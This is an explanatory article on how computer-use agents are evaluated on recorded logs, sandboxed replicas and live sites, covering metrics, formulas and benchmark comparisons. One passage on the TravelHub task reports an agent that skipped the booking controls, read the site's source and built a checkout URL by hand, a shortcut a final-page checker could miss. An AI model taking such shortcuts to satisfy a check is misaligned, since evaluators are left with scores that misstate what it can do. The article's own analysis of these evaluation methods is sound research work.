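# Evaluating interactive agents: recorded logs, controlled environments and live applications

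## Recorded logs, controlled environments and live applications

An interactive agent is an AI system that operates software through the interface made for people. It takes an instruction in plain language, then repeatedly looks at a web page, phone screen or desktop and clicks or types something until it stops. Most current interactive agents run on large language models, and many work directly from screenshots.

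Researchers evaluate interactive agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. This rule is harder to write than one for a quiz, because a task may have many good solutions and the software changes as the agent works. Evaluators can compare the agent's proposed actions with a recording of a person doing the task, let the agent act in software that they run and can reset, or let it act on real websites and apps. All three methods produce a percentage, but percentages from different methods do not mean the same thing.

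### Booking a hotel room

*Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on learning environments for computer-use agents, includes the full record of an agent looking for a room at the LEGOLAND Hotel in Carlsbad, California, from 30 October to 2 November. The agent opened the travel site Orbitz, typed the hotel's name, picked a suggestion, opened the date picker and clicked forward four times to reach October. It chose the dates, submitted the search, filtered the results and found a notice that the hotel was sold out. It reported this at step 16 and stopped.

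An observation is what the agent receives at each step, usually a screenshot or a text version of the page. An action is what the agent sends back, such as a left click at pixel (206, 221). A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions. The state is everything about the software that could affect what happens next, including things the agent never sees, such as how many rooms remain for those nights. *Agent-World* (2026) gives a simple example of a state. Its simulated hotel service, which agents use through tool calls rather than a screen, keeps reservations in a file called bookings.json. The file starts empty, and each booking adds a record to it.

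Suppose a person did the Carlsbad search while a tool saved every page and click. The result is a recorded log, and the person's sequence of actions is the reference path. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,350 such demonstrations on 137 websites; *ScribeAgent* (2024) gives booking a hotel on Airbnb as an example of the tasks. In the test, the agent gets the instruction, one saved page, and the list of actions the annotator, not the agent, had taken so far. It then proposes the next action. A program compares the proposal with the recorded action, without carrying it out, and moves on to the next saved page whether or not the two match. The annotator's recorded path in effect defines success. If the annotator typed the hotel's name before setting the dates, an agent that proposes setting the dates first loses marks, although the real site may accept either order.

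In a controlled environment, the evaluator runs the booking site. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes a mock site called TravelHub, where one task is to select the Deluxe Suite at the hotel Le Meurice and stop before the form for personal details. Clicks now have effects, so a wrong date brings up the wrong results, and the agent has to notice and go back. Afterwards the evaluator can run a state checker, a program that opens the database or file and looks for the booking. A reset then restores the starting state so that the next agent finds the same rooms at the same prices. The build procedure in *WebHarbor* (2026), which makes local mirrors of real websites, checks this by requiring the database to match the original byte for byte after a reset.

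Access to the state does not always show whether an agent succeeded. On the TravelHub task, one agent gave up on the visible controls, found the site's source code, and built a checkout URL by hand with the hotel, room, dates and price already in it, and the checkout page loaded. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the evaluator wanted a room at checkout or evidence that the agent can use a booking site. A checker that looked only at the last page might well miss the difference.

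On a live site, the agent faces the current prices, cookie banner and room availability. The evaluator cannot reset the site or inspect its database, and an agent that presses the final button may buy a real room. A person or a language model, called a model judge, therefore has to judge success by reading the trajectory. For BookingArena, a benchmark that covers Booking.com and other sites, *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge and gives it the final screenshot and the page's URL.

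Task instructions also need careful wording. WebVoyager, a widely used set of live-web tasks, asks the agent to book a hotel near the Louvre for a weekend in March 2024. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) changed "book" to "find" because neither agents nor annotators could be sure whether the task included paying. It also introduced dates that can be adjusted to the day of the test. Even with these changes, the correct answer can vary. When the agent searched Orbitz for Carlsbad, the correct report was that the hotel had no rooms, but a single cancellation would have made that report wrong.

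### The formal picture

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, model all this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for decisions made in sequence, and *VisualWebArena* (2024) does the same. The name is more forbidding than the thing. There is a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a set of observations *O*, and a transition function *T* that gives the next state for every pair of state and action. At step *t* the software is in state *s*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ, and the software moves to

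*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

and returns a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁. The trajectory is then (*o*₀, *a*₀), (*o*₁, *a*₁) and so on. "Partially observable" refers to the gap between *o* and *s*. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, give the example of a screenshot that shows only the application in front, while the state takes in every running process.

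Finally, a reward function scores the attempt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *WebArena* that, for an instruction to place an order, the function checks that an order now exists. The three settings keep different parts of this framework.

| | Recorded log | Controlled environment | Live application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Frozen at the time of recording | The evaluator's choice | Whatever the site holds that day |
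| Transition function | Only along the reference path | Complete | Complete, but outside the evaluator's control |
| Observations | Saved pages | New after each action | New after each action |
| Hidden state | Not available | Open to inspection | Closed |
| Usual test of success | Match with recorded actions | State checker | Person or model judge |

The log's transition function is incomplete because the log contains only the page that followed the annotator's click. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a task fails as soon as the agent takes an action that nobody cached, even if that action begins another valid route. An evaluator with only a log also cannot find out how an agent recovers from its own mistakes, because the agent never reaches the page a mistake would have led to.

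Logs do, however, allow a finer score. The step success rate is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches an accepted one. The task success rate is the share of tasks completed, by whatever test the benchmark uses, and on a log the agent must match every step to complete a task. If the Carlsbad search were a log, an agent that matched fifteen of the sixteen steps would score 94% on steps and fail the task. Sager and colleagues regard task success on a log as a lower bound on the real rate, because the log leaves out valid routes. Controlled and live tests usually give only the task score, because they have no reference path for marking steps.

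In live applications, the problem is that *T* itself changes. Sager and colleagues call an environment dynamic if it can change while the agent is working, as when a notification covers the page, and non-stationary if it changes over longer periods, as when the developer updates the app. Evaluators mostly worry about the second kind of change, which they call drift when changes in applications, content or access alter what a benchmark's tasks require, or whether anyone can still do them. Examples include a redesigned date picker, a closed hotel, and a new CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) on the search page.

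### Reproducibility, realism and validity

A test is reproducible if the same agent, tested again under the stated conditions, gets the same score within sampling error. It is realistic to the extent that its software and tasks resemble those that users encounter. Validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim drawn from it, which here is usually that the agent can do such tasks in real use. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so a score can support a modest claim well but a more ambitious one only weakly.

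A benchmark score can be reproducible without showing that an agent is capable. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs by a leading model and wrote a small script that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, where each task always begins from the same state, the script scored slightly higher than the model it copied. Anyone could reproduce that score, but it is no evidence that the script can use a computer, since a booking script of this sort would click on the wrong hotel as soon as the list changed order. D'Oro and colleagues blame the fixed starting state and do not conclude that OSWorld's tasks are useless.

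WebVoyager has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It uses real websites, so the software is highly realistic. But Akkil and colleagues found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, which research teams had moved forward by differing amounts, often without reporting how. Changing a date can change how many clicks an agent needs in a calendar, and so how hard the task is. Teams also didn't disclose which countries they ran the tests from, and a site's layout may vary by country. Roughly 15% of the tasks made little use of browsing, which weakens the benchmark's validity. One asked for the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model can probably recall without opening a page.

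A test can also be valid for its purpose without being realistic. Agent-World's hotel service, with its six tools and partly synthetic data, does not closely resemble Booking.com. But a correct new record in bookings.json is good evidence for the limited claim that an agent can search, read the room details and book in the right order through tools. A live test can likewise be valid without being reproducible. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had at least two people label every live trajectory, with a third to settle disagreements. Their scores are decent evidence about those agents on those sites at that time, though nobody can rerun the test on the same pages.

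Realism and reproducibility can conflict, but it seems too strong to treat this as a general rule. *ClawBench* (2026) describes the two as a fundamental trade-off, with sandboxed benchmarks (those sealed off from the outside world) at one end and live ones at the other. *WebAnything* (2026) likewise lists the starting state, reproducibility and safe isolation as difficulties of live execution. D'Oro and colleagues, however, treat realism and sandboxing as separate requirements, and in their review OSWorld and VisualWebArena satisfy both.

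A sandbox cannot easily match the breadth of the live web. Xue and colleagues point out that full replicas of modern websites are hard to build, which keeps their number small. Akkil and colleagues list features that simulated sites often lack, such as advanced date pickers and endlessly scrolling pages. Even a good replica becomes outdated as the real site changes. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) criticises WebArena because its websites do not change over time, so its leaderboard can mislead a developer who is choosing an agent for real use.

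### What "offline" means

Papers disagree about what "offline" and "online" mean. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, count Mind2Web as offline and WebArena as online. Xue and colleagues also call WebArena a sandboxed online environment, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "offline" for static trajectories that allow no interaction. But *WebRetriever* (2026) lists both WebArena and Mind2Web as offline, and Akkil and colleagues call WebArena, OSWorld and AndroidWorld "sandboxed offline environments", using "offline" to mean something closer to "not on the public web". *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) describes another usage, common in machine learning generally, in which online evaluation often takes place after deployment.

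Some surveys use other divisions. *OS Agents* (2025) divides environments into static and interactive, and the interactive ones into simulated and real-world. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) has four groups, one of them for remotely hosted workplace software such as WorkArena. Such software falls somewhere between a controlled environment and a live application.

The phrase "offline success rate" is therefore ambiguous about whether the agent's clicks took effect. From here on, log-based or offline evaluation means that the agent's actions are not executed. Online evaluation means that the actions take effect and change what the agent sees next, whether in a controlled environment or on a live application. WebArena is online under this definition, even when it runs on a machine with no internet connection.

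### How the field came to have all three

Early tests, such as World of Bits in 2017, used small artificial web pages. In 2023 Deng and colleagues thought simulated websites were too simple, so they recorded people using real ones for Mind2Web. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) released some 715,000 recorded demonstrations on Android devices in *Android in the Wild*. Within weeks of Mind2Web, Zhou and colleagues objected that saved pages limit an agent to what was cached, and that matching its actions to a recording ignores whether it completed the task. They built WebArena, a set of working websites that any laboratory could host. In 2024 Xie and colleagues extended the idea to the whole desktop with OSWorld, which runs real operating systems in virtual machines, and Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) did the same for phones in *AndroidWorld*. Christopher Rawles had led the work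 on Android in the Wild a year earlier, but in the new paper he and his colleagues warned that scoring agents against demonstrations can mislead, and called online evaluation by outcome "a gold standard". In 2025 Xue and colleagues, including two of Mind2Web's original authors, took many of its tasks back to the live web as Online-Mind2Web. The newest work, WebHarbor and WebAnything from late 2026, tries to avoid the choice between copies and live sites by turning real websites into environments that an evaluator can run locally.

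## Scoring an agent on recorded logs

Log-based evaluation is the simplest of the three methods to run because it needs only recorded demonstrations, an agent and a short program that compares actions, without a running phone or browser. Researchers still use it routinely. For example, *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a paper on agents that choose among the elements of a web page, reports scores on both Mind2Web's recordings and WebArena.

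### From demonstration to score

Annotators first have to record the demonstrations. For Android in the Wild, Rawles and colleagues gave each annotator a written instruction and an emulated phone that started on a random screen. Annotators had to do the task as if a friend had asked them to, avoid unrelated clicks, and finish by marking the task complete or impossible. Software stored every screen and gesture. For *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older adults, annotators used physical phones, and their tool also saved the interface's element tree, which lists the buttons and text fields on a screen.

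The test then runs as it does for Mind2Web, one recorded screen at a time. At step *i* the agent proposes

*â*ᵢ = π(*g*, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *o*ᵢ)

where *g* is the instruction, *o*ᵢ is the recorded screen, *a*₁ to *a*ᵢ₋₁ are the demonstrator's earlier actions, and π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) uses the term "reconstructed history" for this input.

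The program then decides whether *â*ᵢ matches the recorded action *a*ᵢ. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that are typical of current work. The two actions must be of the same type. A click must land inside the box of the element that the demonstrator clicked, typed text must match the recorded text, and a scroll must go in the recorded direction. The paper also reports a separate "grounding" score for clicks, which accepts any point whose distance from the recorded point is within 14% of the screen's width.

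The 14% limit comes from Android in the Wild. Rawles and colleagues also accepted two taps inside the same box, after enlarging the box to 240% of its size, and any two scrolls along the same axis. Read literally, the scroll rule counts scrolling up as a match for scrolling down. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, 14% is 151 pixels, so the accepted circle spans more than a quarter of the screen's width. In a list of settings, that circle can easily cover the wrong switch. *See, Think, Act* (2025), which studies toggles, therefore lowers the limit to 4% for toggles and keeps 14% for general tasks.

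Rules for matching text vary as much. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) accepts typed text with a similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule like that could accept "31 October" in place of "30 October", since nine of the ten characters match, and an agent that typed the wrong date would book the wrong night. Other rules allow harmless differences. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), which introduced the widely used AndroidControl recordings, treats the system's "back" command as equivalent to clicking an on-screen Back button, and opening an app as equivalent to clicking an element with the app's name. Evaluators should check these rules before comparing two published step scores.

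Averaging the matches gives the score. Let *m*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the agent matches step *j* of task *i* and 0 if it does not, with *N* tasks and *T*ᵢ steps in task *i*. Then

step success rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *T*ᵢ

task success rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every step matches. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) follows Mind2Web's metrics and averages step scores within each task before averaging across tasks, so a three-step task counts as much as a fifteen-step one. *Android in the Zoo* (2024) adds an intermediate measure, goal progress, which records how far along the path the first error occurs.

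### An eight-step example

Suppose an agent attempts an eight-step task and picks a valid action, meaning one that moves the task forward, 95% of the time. Many screens offer several valid actions, so suppose also that the agent's valid actions match the recorded ones 70% of the time. The chance of a match at each step is then 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665.

| What counts as success | Chance per step | Chance over eight steps |
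|---|---|---|
| Matching the recorded action | 0.665 | 4% |
| Taking any valid action | 0.95 | 66% |
| Taking any valid action, or repairing the error half the time | 0.975 | 82% |

The same agent has a task success rate of 4% on the log but might finish 82% of such tasks in working software. Its step success rate of 66.5% is close to the 66% chance of acting validly throughout, shown in the second row, only because the task has eight steps. On a sixteen-step task, the step success rate would still be 66.5%, but the chance of acting validly throughout would fall to 44%.

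A second agent has learned the demonstrators' habits. Only 90% of its actions are valid, but 90% of those are the recorded ones. It therefore matches the log on 81% of steps and 19% of whole tasks, far more than the first agent on both measures. Yet it would complete eight steps without an invalid action in only 43% of attempts, compared with 66% for the first agent. Scoring against a log can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order as well as score both too low.

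The arithmetic assumes that steps succeed independently, which is crude but roughly accurate. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 109 recorded tasks in Chinese phone apps, averaging five steps each. The agent matched 77.4% of the steps. If steps were independent, the expected success rate on a five-step task would be 28%, and the agent scored 29.3% on whole tasks.

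### Errors in both directions

Agents probably lose the most marks for valid actions that differ from the recorded ones. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) could estimate this loss in *BacktrackAgent* because one of their datasets, Mobile3M, is a graph of app pages that shows where unrecorded actions lead. Their agent reached the reference path's last page on 54.1% of 2,689 test tasks, but matched every recorded action on only 33.5%. About 550 tasks ended on the right page but failed the strict test. A few of those may be real failures, since an agent can order the wrong size of coffee and still reach the checkout. Recordings that accept several paths, which the next section covers, recover some of the lost marks.

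Errors in the recordings can also lower an agent's score. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found errors in the action types or coordinates of roughly 20% of AndroidControl and corrected them before testing. Under strict matching, a perfect agent could have been marked wrong on about one step in five of the uncorrected data. Scoring on logs also gives an agent no credit for recovering from mistakes. Zheng and colleagues observed GPT-4V detecting that a phone number was in the wrong format and proposing a correction. This is useful on a live form but irrelevant to a log in which the demonstrator entered the number correctly.

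Other features of the method make the agent look better than it is. Before each step, the program puts the agent on a correct page with a correct history, so an agent that would have gone to the wrong website at step 1 still gets a fair chance at steps 2 to 8. The agent also never faces the consequences of its actions, so it loses no points for a click that fails to register or for never checking whether its actions worked.

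Test designers sometimes make the steps even easier. *Why Generate a Click?* shows its agent a window of the page that always contains the recorded element, so the agent does not have to scroll to find it. The paper also reports an analysis that counts as failures 372 steps whose recorded element cannot be shown. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* leaves out steps where the agent's action is not in both the agent's and the benchmark's set of actions. This is fair to each agent, but two agents' scores may come from different steps.

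These biases affect the two scores differently. Suppose an agent always gives the same answer to the same input and matches all eight recorded actions exactly. In unchanged software, it will take the recorded first action, reach the recorded second screen, take the recorded second action, and so on to the end. The corrected history didn't help it, because there was nothing to correct. Under these conditions, the task success rate on a log is a lower bound, as Sager and colleagues hold. Loose matching, randomness in the agent or a change in the app can invalidate the bound. The step success rate is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

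### When the agent leaves the recorded path

The 66% in the example also depends on the agent acting as well on pages it has reached by itself as on recorded ones. This may not hold, because an agent trained on demonstrations has seen few of the pages that follow a mistake, so one error makes the next more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that this problem, known in imitation learning as compounding error, can make the expected number of mistakes grow with the square of the task's length. If the agent in the example never acts validly again after its first error, it will make an average of 1.6 wrong moves over eight steps, compared with the 0.4 expected from its 5% error rate on recorded pages.

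Yang and colleagues work out what a log can guarantee about online success. Let *J* be the chance of completing the task online, *H* the number of steps, *M* the step success rate on the log, and *η* the chance that the agent picks a valid action other than the recorded one. *C* is the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state at some step and how often that state occurs in the recordings. Then

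*J* ≥ 1 − *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − *η*)

The bracketed term is the chance of an invalid action on a recorded page. Multiplying by *C* allows for the agent's different mix of pages, and multiplying by *H* allows for an error at any step. In the example, *M* = 0.665 and *η* = 0.285. With *C* at its minimum of 1, the formula guarantees at least 60%, slightly below the 66% calculated directly.

In practice the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee. *η* cannot be estimated from an ordinary log, and with *η* set to zero the right-hand side is far below zero. *C* is also larger than 1 in any realistic case. Every attempt at an eight-step task begins on its first page, which makes up only an eighth of the recorded steps, so *C* is at least 8. If the agent can reach a page that nobody recorded, the theorem does not apply. It is still useful because it identifies what must stay stable for step scores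 to predict online success, namely the pages agents visit and how often they choose valid actions that were not recorded.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recorded path stops applying to a different agent, using software repair tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Gonuguntla let one language model work for part of a task, rebuilt the environment at that point, and had a second model continue. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the two paths split after only 3% to 8% of the first model's remaining steps. When it came 70% of the way through, they split after 34% to 39%.

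Some of this is noise. When a model continued its own work from the early point, the matching share was 27% for one model and 74% for the other. Gonuguntla also compared commands character by character, so two differently written commands with the same effect count as a split. Her models were small and solved at most 3% of tasks, which left five cases where a prediction about success mattered. A predictor that used the logs got all five wrong. The experiment is better evidence about the paths agents take than about whether they succeed, and it does not involve graphical interfaces. Still, an evaluator who scores a new agent on a history it did not produce is mostly scoring it in situations it would not have reached.

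### Reweighting the demonstrations

Statistics has a standard remedy for data that the wrong policy collected. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from the records of another, and its basic tool is importance sampling. Suppose there are *n* recordings, and let *R*ᵢ be 1 if recording *i* ended in success. Let *b*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action *a*ₜ after history *h*ₜ, which includes the current screen, and let π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) be the agent's probability of doing the same. The estimate of the agent's success rate is

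*V̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *R*ᵢ Πₜ [ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / *b*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) ]

A recording gets more weight if the agent would have been more likely than the demonstrator to produce it. The estimate is correct on average if *b*, the demonstrator's probability of taking each action, is known and is above zero for every action the agent might take.

Neither condition holds for interface logs. Nobody recorded the probability that an annotator would enter the hotel before the dates, and an evaluator can't estimate it from one demonstration per task. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty for logs produced by agents, which may mix several agent versions and settings. Android in the Wild is a partial exception. Its Google apps portion has 625,542 recordings of 306 instructions, about 2,000 each, so an evaluator could at least count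 how often annotators chose each route.

More recordings would not solve the second problem, the lack of overlap, because an action the demonstrator never takes will not appear in any number of that demonstrator's logs. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) avoids the long product by reweighting single pairs of state and action, but its method still has this limit. Interface logs make the problem worse because annotators mostly record successes. If every recording succeeds, the formula estimates how often the agent would follow a route that some demonstrator might have taken, and it leaves out successes by other routes. Gonuguntla adds that a language model's actions are free text, so a demonstrator's probability of producing most of them is practically zero.

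Even with perfect overlap, the weights become more uneven as tasks grow longer. Suppose every screen offers two valid buttons, demonstrators press each half the time, and the agent presses one of them nine times in ten. The ratio at each step is then 1.8 or 0.2. After eight steps, a few recordings carry nearly all the weight, and 1,000 demonstrations of the task are worth about as much as 19 runs by the agent itself. After sixteen steps, which is fewer than many interface tasks take, they are worth less than one.

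### Logs and online tests side by side

Researchers have therefore had to check logs by running both kinds of test. For Android in the Wild, Rawles and colleagues had people judge about 86 of an agent's attempts in each of several test conditions. The task success rate on the log was always too low, as expected, but the step success rate rose and fell with the human verdicts, most reliably on short tasks. This is encouraging, but they tested only one agent across these conditions and did not rank different agents. The judges also failed any attempt that contained a wrong action, so the agent got no credit for recovering from a mistake, just as on the log.

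A 2024 comparison by Zheng and colleagues did the most to discredit logs. They built SeeAct, an agent that uses GPT-4V, and tested it on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first on the recordings and then on the live websites, where a person watched each attempt and judged the result. SeeAct completed 3.3% of the tasks on the recordings and 37.8% live. FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model trained on Mind2Web demonstrations, completed 4.4% on the recordings and 8.9% live.

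Later that year, *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar test on 40 tasks. MindAct, the agent from the original Mind2Web paper, matched 44.3% of recorded steps, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct's completion rate was 25.5% and GPT-4's was 41.1%. This rate is a different measure from step matching: it is the share of "key nodes" reached, meaning waypoints that any successful route must pass. Converting the whole-task percentages from both papers into numbers of tasks shows how much evidence supports each change in ranking.

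| Test | Agent | Log, every step matched | Log, one mismatch allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tasks | FLAN-T5-XL | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| 90 tasks | GPT-4, text only | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 90 tasks | SeeAct | 3 | 11 | 34 |
| 40 tasks | MindAct | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 40 tasks | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 tasks | GPT-4 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

The reversal between SeeAct and FLAN-T5-XL looks real. SeeAct led by 26 tasks live, too many for chance. FLAN-T5-XL led by only one task on the strict log, which would mean nothing alone, but its lead grows to 11 tasks when one mismatch is allowed. It also matched more steps, 53.5% to 40.2% on new tasks from familiar websites. The evidence for a reversal between FLAN-T5-XL and GPT-4 is weaker, because the leads are only three tasks on the strict log and four live. MindAct and GPT-4 differ by two tasks on the log and one live, so evidence for a reversal between them has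 to come from the step and completion rates.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the scoring method. Zheng and colleagues updated dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked, so the live set differed slightly from the recorded one. Pan and colleagues tested MindAct, which was trained in 2023, on the websites as they were in 2024, after some Mind2Web tasks had expired. They suggest that MindAct had not adapted to changes in the sites. But like the second agent in the eight-step example, FLAN-T5-XL and MindAct had been trained on demonstrations by the same annotators whose choices served as the answer key.

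Zeng and colleagues made a third comparison in 2025. Of their 109 recorded tasks, 86 could also run online, where GPT-4o judged the attempts. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 29.3% on the log and 38.9% online, a much smaller gain than SeeAct's. The tasks were short, which gives mismatches fewer steps over which to accumulate. Their own agent, UItron, also scored higher online, but the version they ran online had additional training, so its gain is weak evidence of how logs affect scores. UItron beat UI-TARS in both settings. The published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 109 or 86, so readers cannot recover the task counts from them.

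Scoring on recorded logs shows the same weakness with newer models, although the two kinds of test used different tasks. In October 2026 Yu and colleagues reported that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were almost level on AndroidControl's recorded steps, at 55.6% and 57.3%. But on AndroidWorld, where the agents operate working apps, Gemini scored about twice as high as Qwen, with 58.9% against 27.7%, or 66 of the 112 tasks against 31.

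The same paper shows how a log can mislead a developer who is deciding whether to keep a new component. Yu and colleagues added a module that rescores an agent's candidate actions. With GPT-5.6 as the agent, the module lowered the step success rate on AndroidControl from 59.8% to 58.5% but raised success on AndroidWorld from 54.5% to 61.6%, a gain of eight tasks. Yang and colleagues found a milder disagreement between the two kinds of test when comparing agents. Their GUI-Libra-8B, which was trained on demonstrations, beat a GPT-5 agent on recorded Android steps (64.3% to 61.3%) but lost to it on AndroidWorld (42.6% to 48.7%). The recorded test had only 398 steps, so the three-point lead could be due to chance.

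Researchers working on self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) examined whether a driving model can be judged without letting it drive. Codevilla and colleagues trained a varied set of models, had them drive through a simulated city, and correlated driving quality with several measures of how well each model predicted recorded data. The measures they proposed correlated with driving quality more than 60% better than mean squared error, the usual choice, although a relative gain of that size does not mean the final correlation was high. Most interface benchmarks have inherited their matching rules, and this result suggests that those rules are worth testing against online results before anyone relies on them.

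### Where logs remain useful

Scoring on logs is fast because each recorded step can be scored independently. An evaluator can send thousands of steps to a model at once, with no pages to load and nothing to reset. The test also stays the same for years, unlike a live site. But the result of a single pass over a log may not be repeatable, because the agent's answers can vary. One of Gonuguntla's models differed from its own earlier run in more than 90% of repeats, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

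The hardest advantage of recorded logs to replace is their coverage of commercial apps. Zeng and colleagues count 833 apps in AndroidControl's recordings, and many commercial apps require an account, a phone number or a payment card. Zeng and colleagues dropped 23 of their 109 tasks from the online test because of failures and the risks of automatic login. *ElderBench* includes a recorded test set alongside its online one because of account states, changing content and login restrictions. Recordings are also safe, whereas Zheng and colleagues had to check every live action before it ran in case the agent placed an order.

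Logs also help locate faults. When SeeAct chose page elements by itself, it matched 39.1% of steps on a sample of 30 tasks. When a person found the element it described, the figure rose to 61.9%, so the agent often knew what to do but could not identify the right element on the page. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) applies the same approach to a phone agent that must carry information from one screen to another. On 6,479 recorded steps, training raised the share of correct interface actions from 29.2% to 36.3% and the score for saving a fact at the right moment from 19.9 to 48.0. A task success rate would have combined the two improvements into one number, leaving a developer unable to tell which skill still needed work.

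## Making recorded logs accept more than one right path

For many commercial apps a recorded log is the only practical test, so several research groups have tried to fix the weaknesses of logs. Some list more accepted actions at each step. Others join recorded screens into a graph that the agent can move around in, or keep the agent's own earlier outputs in its history. The designers of these methods sometimes call them "semi-online" or "interactive", but all of them are still log-based, because the agent's actions never reach a working app.

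### Several accepted actions at each step

One obvious fix is to record the other right answers too. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) does this for 508 tasks in 66 Android apps. It keeps one default route per task and lists the alternative actions on each screen of that route, because recording every valid route was impractical. For the 105 tasks taken from AndroidWorld, one route per task requires 991 screens, and Im, Jo and colleagues estimate that all valid routes would require about 6,533.

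Their pilot studies showed that annotators find it hard to pick one default among several plausible actions, but are good at striking wrong actions off a list. The annotation procedure follows from this:

1. Im and colleagues took the tasks and default routes from four existing datasets, so that nobody had to choose a default.
2. Two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed every action on each screen that might bring the task closer to completion.
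3. Annotators without special expertise deleted wrong proposals and added valid actions that the models had missed.
4. Three annotators checked each step independently, and the majority decided which actions to accept.

This produced 12,339 accepted actions on 4,173 screens, an average of 2.95 per screen. Im and colleagues infer that a single-path log has up to a 66% chance of rejecting a valid action. That figure (1 − 1/2.95) is for an agent that picks at random among the valid actions. Real agents probably favour the obvious button, which is often the one the demonstrator pressed, so the chance of rejecting a valid action at each step should usually be smaller.

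The list of accepted actions has to be nearly complete. The agent from the eight-step example would pass 66% of tasks if the list contained all of its valid choices, but only 29% if the list contained 90% of them.

During the test, an action is correct if it matches any accepted action, and one incorrect action fails the task. Whichever accepted action the agent chose, the program shows the next screen of the default route and records the default action in the agent's history. Suppose the default route for a hotel search is to enter the hotel's name and then the dates, but setting the dates first is also accepted. An agent that sets the dates first is marked correct. The next screen shows the name filled in and the dates still empty, and the history lists typing the name as the agent's own action. The agent sets the dates again and is marked correct again, without having to enter the name.

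*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentNetBench, a desktop benchmark that also accepts any of several actions at each step. Its tasks come from AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 demonstrations on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. In desktop recordings, a screenshot taken at the moment of a click shows the pointer already on the right button, which gives away the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore use the last visibly different frame from before the mouse began to move.

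Accepting extra actions does not help an agent whose habits differ from the log's conventions. On MobiBench, the open model GUI-Owl-7B completed none of the 508 tasks. When Im and colleagues ignored the steps of opening the app and declaring the task finished, it completed 36.2%. They attribute the failures to its training data, in which each of these actions appears only once per task. But *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* lists the same model at 66.4% on AndroidWorld, where it also has to open apps and recognize when to stop. It seems at least as likely that the model performs these steps differently from how the log records them. An evaluator who sees a score near zero should check which steps fail before drawing conclusions about the agent.

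### One agent scored four ways

Im and colleagues checked their method against online results more directly than most. They ran one agent, M3A with GPT-4.1, on the 105 AndroidWorld tasks and averaged three runs. They scored it with AndroidWorld's own state checkers, on a single-path log, and on the multi-branch log. Three people also judged the full records of its attempts, with 93% agreement. Evaluation on the logs was about five times as fast as the online test.

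| Scoring method | Up to 25 elements per screen | 26 to 40 | More than 40 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 46.5% | 24.4% | 17.4% | 32.3% |
| AndroidWorld's checkers, online | 44.6% | 23.2% | 14.6% | 30.6% |
| Single-path log | 20.9% | 6.5% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Multi-branch log | 41.9% | 21.7% | 47.9% | 34.0% |

On simpler screens, the single-path log misses more than half of the successes that people see, and accepting extra actions recovers most of them. On screens with more than 40 elements, however, the multi-branch log counts nearly three times as many successes as people do. The total looks accurate partly because this overestimate cancels small underestimates elsewhere.

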